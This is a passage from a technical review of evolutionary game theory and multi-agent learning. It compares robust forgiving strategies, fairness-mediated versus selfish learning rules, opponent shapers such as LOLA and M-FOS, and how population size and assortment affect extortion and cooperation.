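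Chen and Fu's unbending player, a generous player that forgives one defection in five, is an example. It loses to an extorter with a factor of 3, averaging −1.80 to the extorter's −1.40. But extorters get −2 against each other, while generous players get −1 against each other. The generous player therefore scores 0.20 more than an extorter when extorters are common and 0.40 more when generous players are common, so it takes over a large population.

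Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy *robust* in a population of N if selection never helps a single mutant to replace it. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage would spread to the whole population with probability 1/N, and no mutant can exceed that chance against a robust strategy. If the generous player loses 1 relative to full cooperation, let its partner's loss be χ. When selection is weak, the strategy is robust if χ is below 1 and at least

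(N + 1)/(2N − 1).

The threshold is just over one half in a large population, so the partner must lose at least half as much as the generous player. Otherwise, exploiting the generous player would be too advantageous.

For a player who always returns cooperation and forgives a fraction q of defections, χ equals (1 − 2q)/(1 + q) in the IPD above. The condition then limits how much the player can forgive:

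| Population | Smallest robust χ | Most forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.80 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 19.6% |
| Very large | 0.50 | 20% |

Tit-for-tat, which never forgives a defection, has a χ of exactly 1 and isn't robust. To be robust, a strategy needs to forgive some defections, but not too many.

Stewart and Plotkin also let populations explore all memory-one strategies. All but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust zero-determinant strategies as they would have by chance. Pavlov-like strategies did well too, although Pavlov isn't robust.

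These results concern fixed strategies, not learning rules, but they suggest what a successful rule has to learn. It should cooperate with its own kind, make exploitation unprofitable, and tolerate scoring less than its partner.

### Selfish and fairness-minded learning

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* applies selection directly to learning rules. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues compared a selfish rule with fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). Under both rules, a learner tries small random changes to a memory-one policy, and the rules differ only in which changes it keeps. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises the learner's own payoff against the partner's current policy, so it is a naive learner that doesn't use gradients.

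FMTL has two goals, efficiency and fairness. With probability ω it keeps a change only if the change raises the two players' total payoff. Otherwise it keeps a change only if the change narrows the gap between them. The probability depends on the current gap d:

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²).

In the main experiment, mutual cooperation had a payoff of 1, mutual defection had a payoff of 0, and σ was 0.1. When the players' payoffs are equal, FMTL always tries to raise the total. It does so 61% of the time when the payoffs differ by 0.1, and only about 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

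About 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation from random starts, but most pairs did when just one of the two learners used FMTL. Selfish pairs that started in mutual defection stayed there, while pairs with an FMTL learner reliably escaped. Payoffs are equal at mutual defection, so the FMTL learner tries some cooperation to raise the total payoff. Once its cooperation depends strongly enough on what its partner does, the selfish learner's best reply is to cooperate.

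FMTL in effect shapes its partner, but it doesn't predict or simulate the partner's learning. It still requires information about both players' payoffs to determine whether a change would raise their total or narrow the gap between them.

McAvoy and colleagues then used the average payoffs after a given number of learning steps in the replicator equation. The outcome depended on how long agents had to learn:

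- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. A population of FMTL learners earned more than a selfish one, but a selfish newcomer could exploit it.
- With somewhat more steps, the rule that was common enough at the start won.
- After about 60 steps, FMTL took over from any starting share. It spread even when it began at 0.1% of the population.

In every game, a selfish learner earned at least as much as its FMTL partner, yet selfish learning died out. An FMTL learner raised its partner's payoff along with its own, and a selfish learner paired with another selfish learner got no such help. Timing matters for shapers too, since they often give up reward early to change what a partner learns.

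FMTL also won in the stag hunt and in some versions of Snowdrift. Selfish learning could survive in games where selfish pairs reached the highest total payoff but divided it unequally. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so a fairer division gave FMTL no advantage.

Both of FMTL's goals, total payoff and fairness, were necessary. A learner that optimised only total payoff kept cooperating while its selfish partner defected. One that optimised only fairness reached equal but low payoffs, and one that combined fairness with its own payoff did no better than a selfish learner.

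McAvoy and colleagues gave FMTL an advantage by choosing σ separately for each game, usually to maximise FMTL's payoff against a selfish learner, though they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. They also let only these two rules compete, so the result doesn't show whether FMTL would survive competition with LOLA or M-FOS.

### Population size and who meets whom

Extorters do best in very small populations, because beating a partner matters more there than earning a high score. Suppose a population of N players contains one Pavlov player, and the rest are extorters with an extortion factor of 3. If the Pavlov player earns a surplus of s over mutual defection in each match, each extorter earns 3s from its match with the Pavlov player and no surplus from the other extorters. An extorter's average surplus over its N − 1 matches is therefore 3s/(N − 1), so the Pavlov player does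 better if N > 4. For an extortion factor of χ, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the condition as N > 1 + χ. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, selection did not favour extortion in populations larger than about ten.

The result for FMTL is limited for the same reason. It relies on the replicator equation, which assumes a very large population. In a population of two, selection would not disfavour a selfish learner that never scores less than its partner.

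In Chicken, a single LOLA agent among M-FOS agents keeps its gain of 0.87 because it never meets another LOLA agent. If the population has fewer than 98 agents, adding a second LOLA agent leaves both LOLA agents worse off than the M-FOS agents.

Agents may also meet others using the same learning rule more often than chance predicts. This helps rules that cooperate with themselves and hurts rules that don't. McAvoy and colleagues found that FMTL's advantage grows when agents interact only with neighbours on a network. FMTL may then need fewer learning steps to take over. In Chicken, LOLA newcomers earn less than M-FOS residents, and so can't invade, if they meet each other in just over 1% of their matches.

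Extortion can last if extorters never meet each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and symbionts as two separate populations, with each match between a host and a symbiont. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at similar speeds, but when the symbionts evolved much faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts gained by changing slowly, as a shaper does when it keeps its policy fixed while its partner learns.

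An agent can get a similar benefit by recognising its own kind. Adami and Hintze gave their zero-determinant players a tag that let them cooperate with each other and use the original strategy on everyone else. These players could displace defectors if they started as more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expected the advantage to be short-lived, because other players could evolve to copy the tag. Shapers that infer a partner's type from its moves don't need a tag, but another agent might learn to imitate the moves they look for.

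### What if the naive learners disappear?

Shapers in mixed pools learned to cooperate with each other partly because they also trained against naive learners. Once shapers cooperate, however, selection could eliminate the naive learners that helped them learn to do so. If shapers get −1 from each other and −0.71 from naive learners, they always score at least −1, while naive learners score at most −1.57.

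The pressure on shapers would weaken as naive learners became rarer, though a small supply of new naive learners could maintain some of it. If 1% of agents went back to naive learning in each unit of time in the replicator equation, then with LOLA's lead of 0.50, naive learners would settle at about 2% of the population. Even a tiny share of naive learners can make mutual defection unstable for shapers, but it may not change the shapers' policies fast enough to matter.

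Trained cooperators stay cooperative if their policies are frozen, but they could drift towards too much forgiveness if they keep learning. Stewart and Plotkin's robust strategies have the same weakness, because selection doesn't prevent a mutant with equal payoffs from replacing them by chance.

A naive learner that then entered the population would learn to defect and earn more than the cooperators. Naive learners would spread again, and shapers would once more gain by punishing defection. The population might therefore cycle between the two kinds of learner instead of stabilising.

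The evolutionary simulations give some reason to expect cooperation to last longer than this suggests. Large populations were often near reciprocal strategies despite having no naive learners. Random mutants kept appearing, and those that defected did badly against players who still retaliated. The mutants had much the same role as the random opponents that kept small neural networks adapting within an episode. A population of shapers might need a similar source of variety.

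No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested this by letting shapers and naive learners compete for shares of a population. The recent mixed-pool experiments fixed the share of each kind in advance. A direct test would let those shares change with the agents' scores and keep training the shapers after no naive learners remained.
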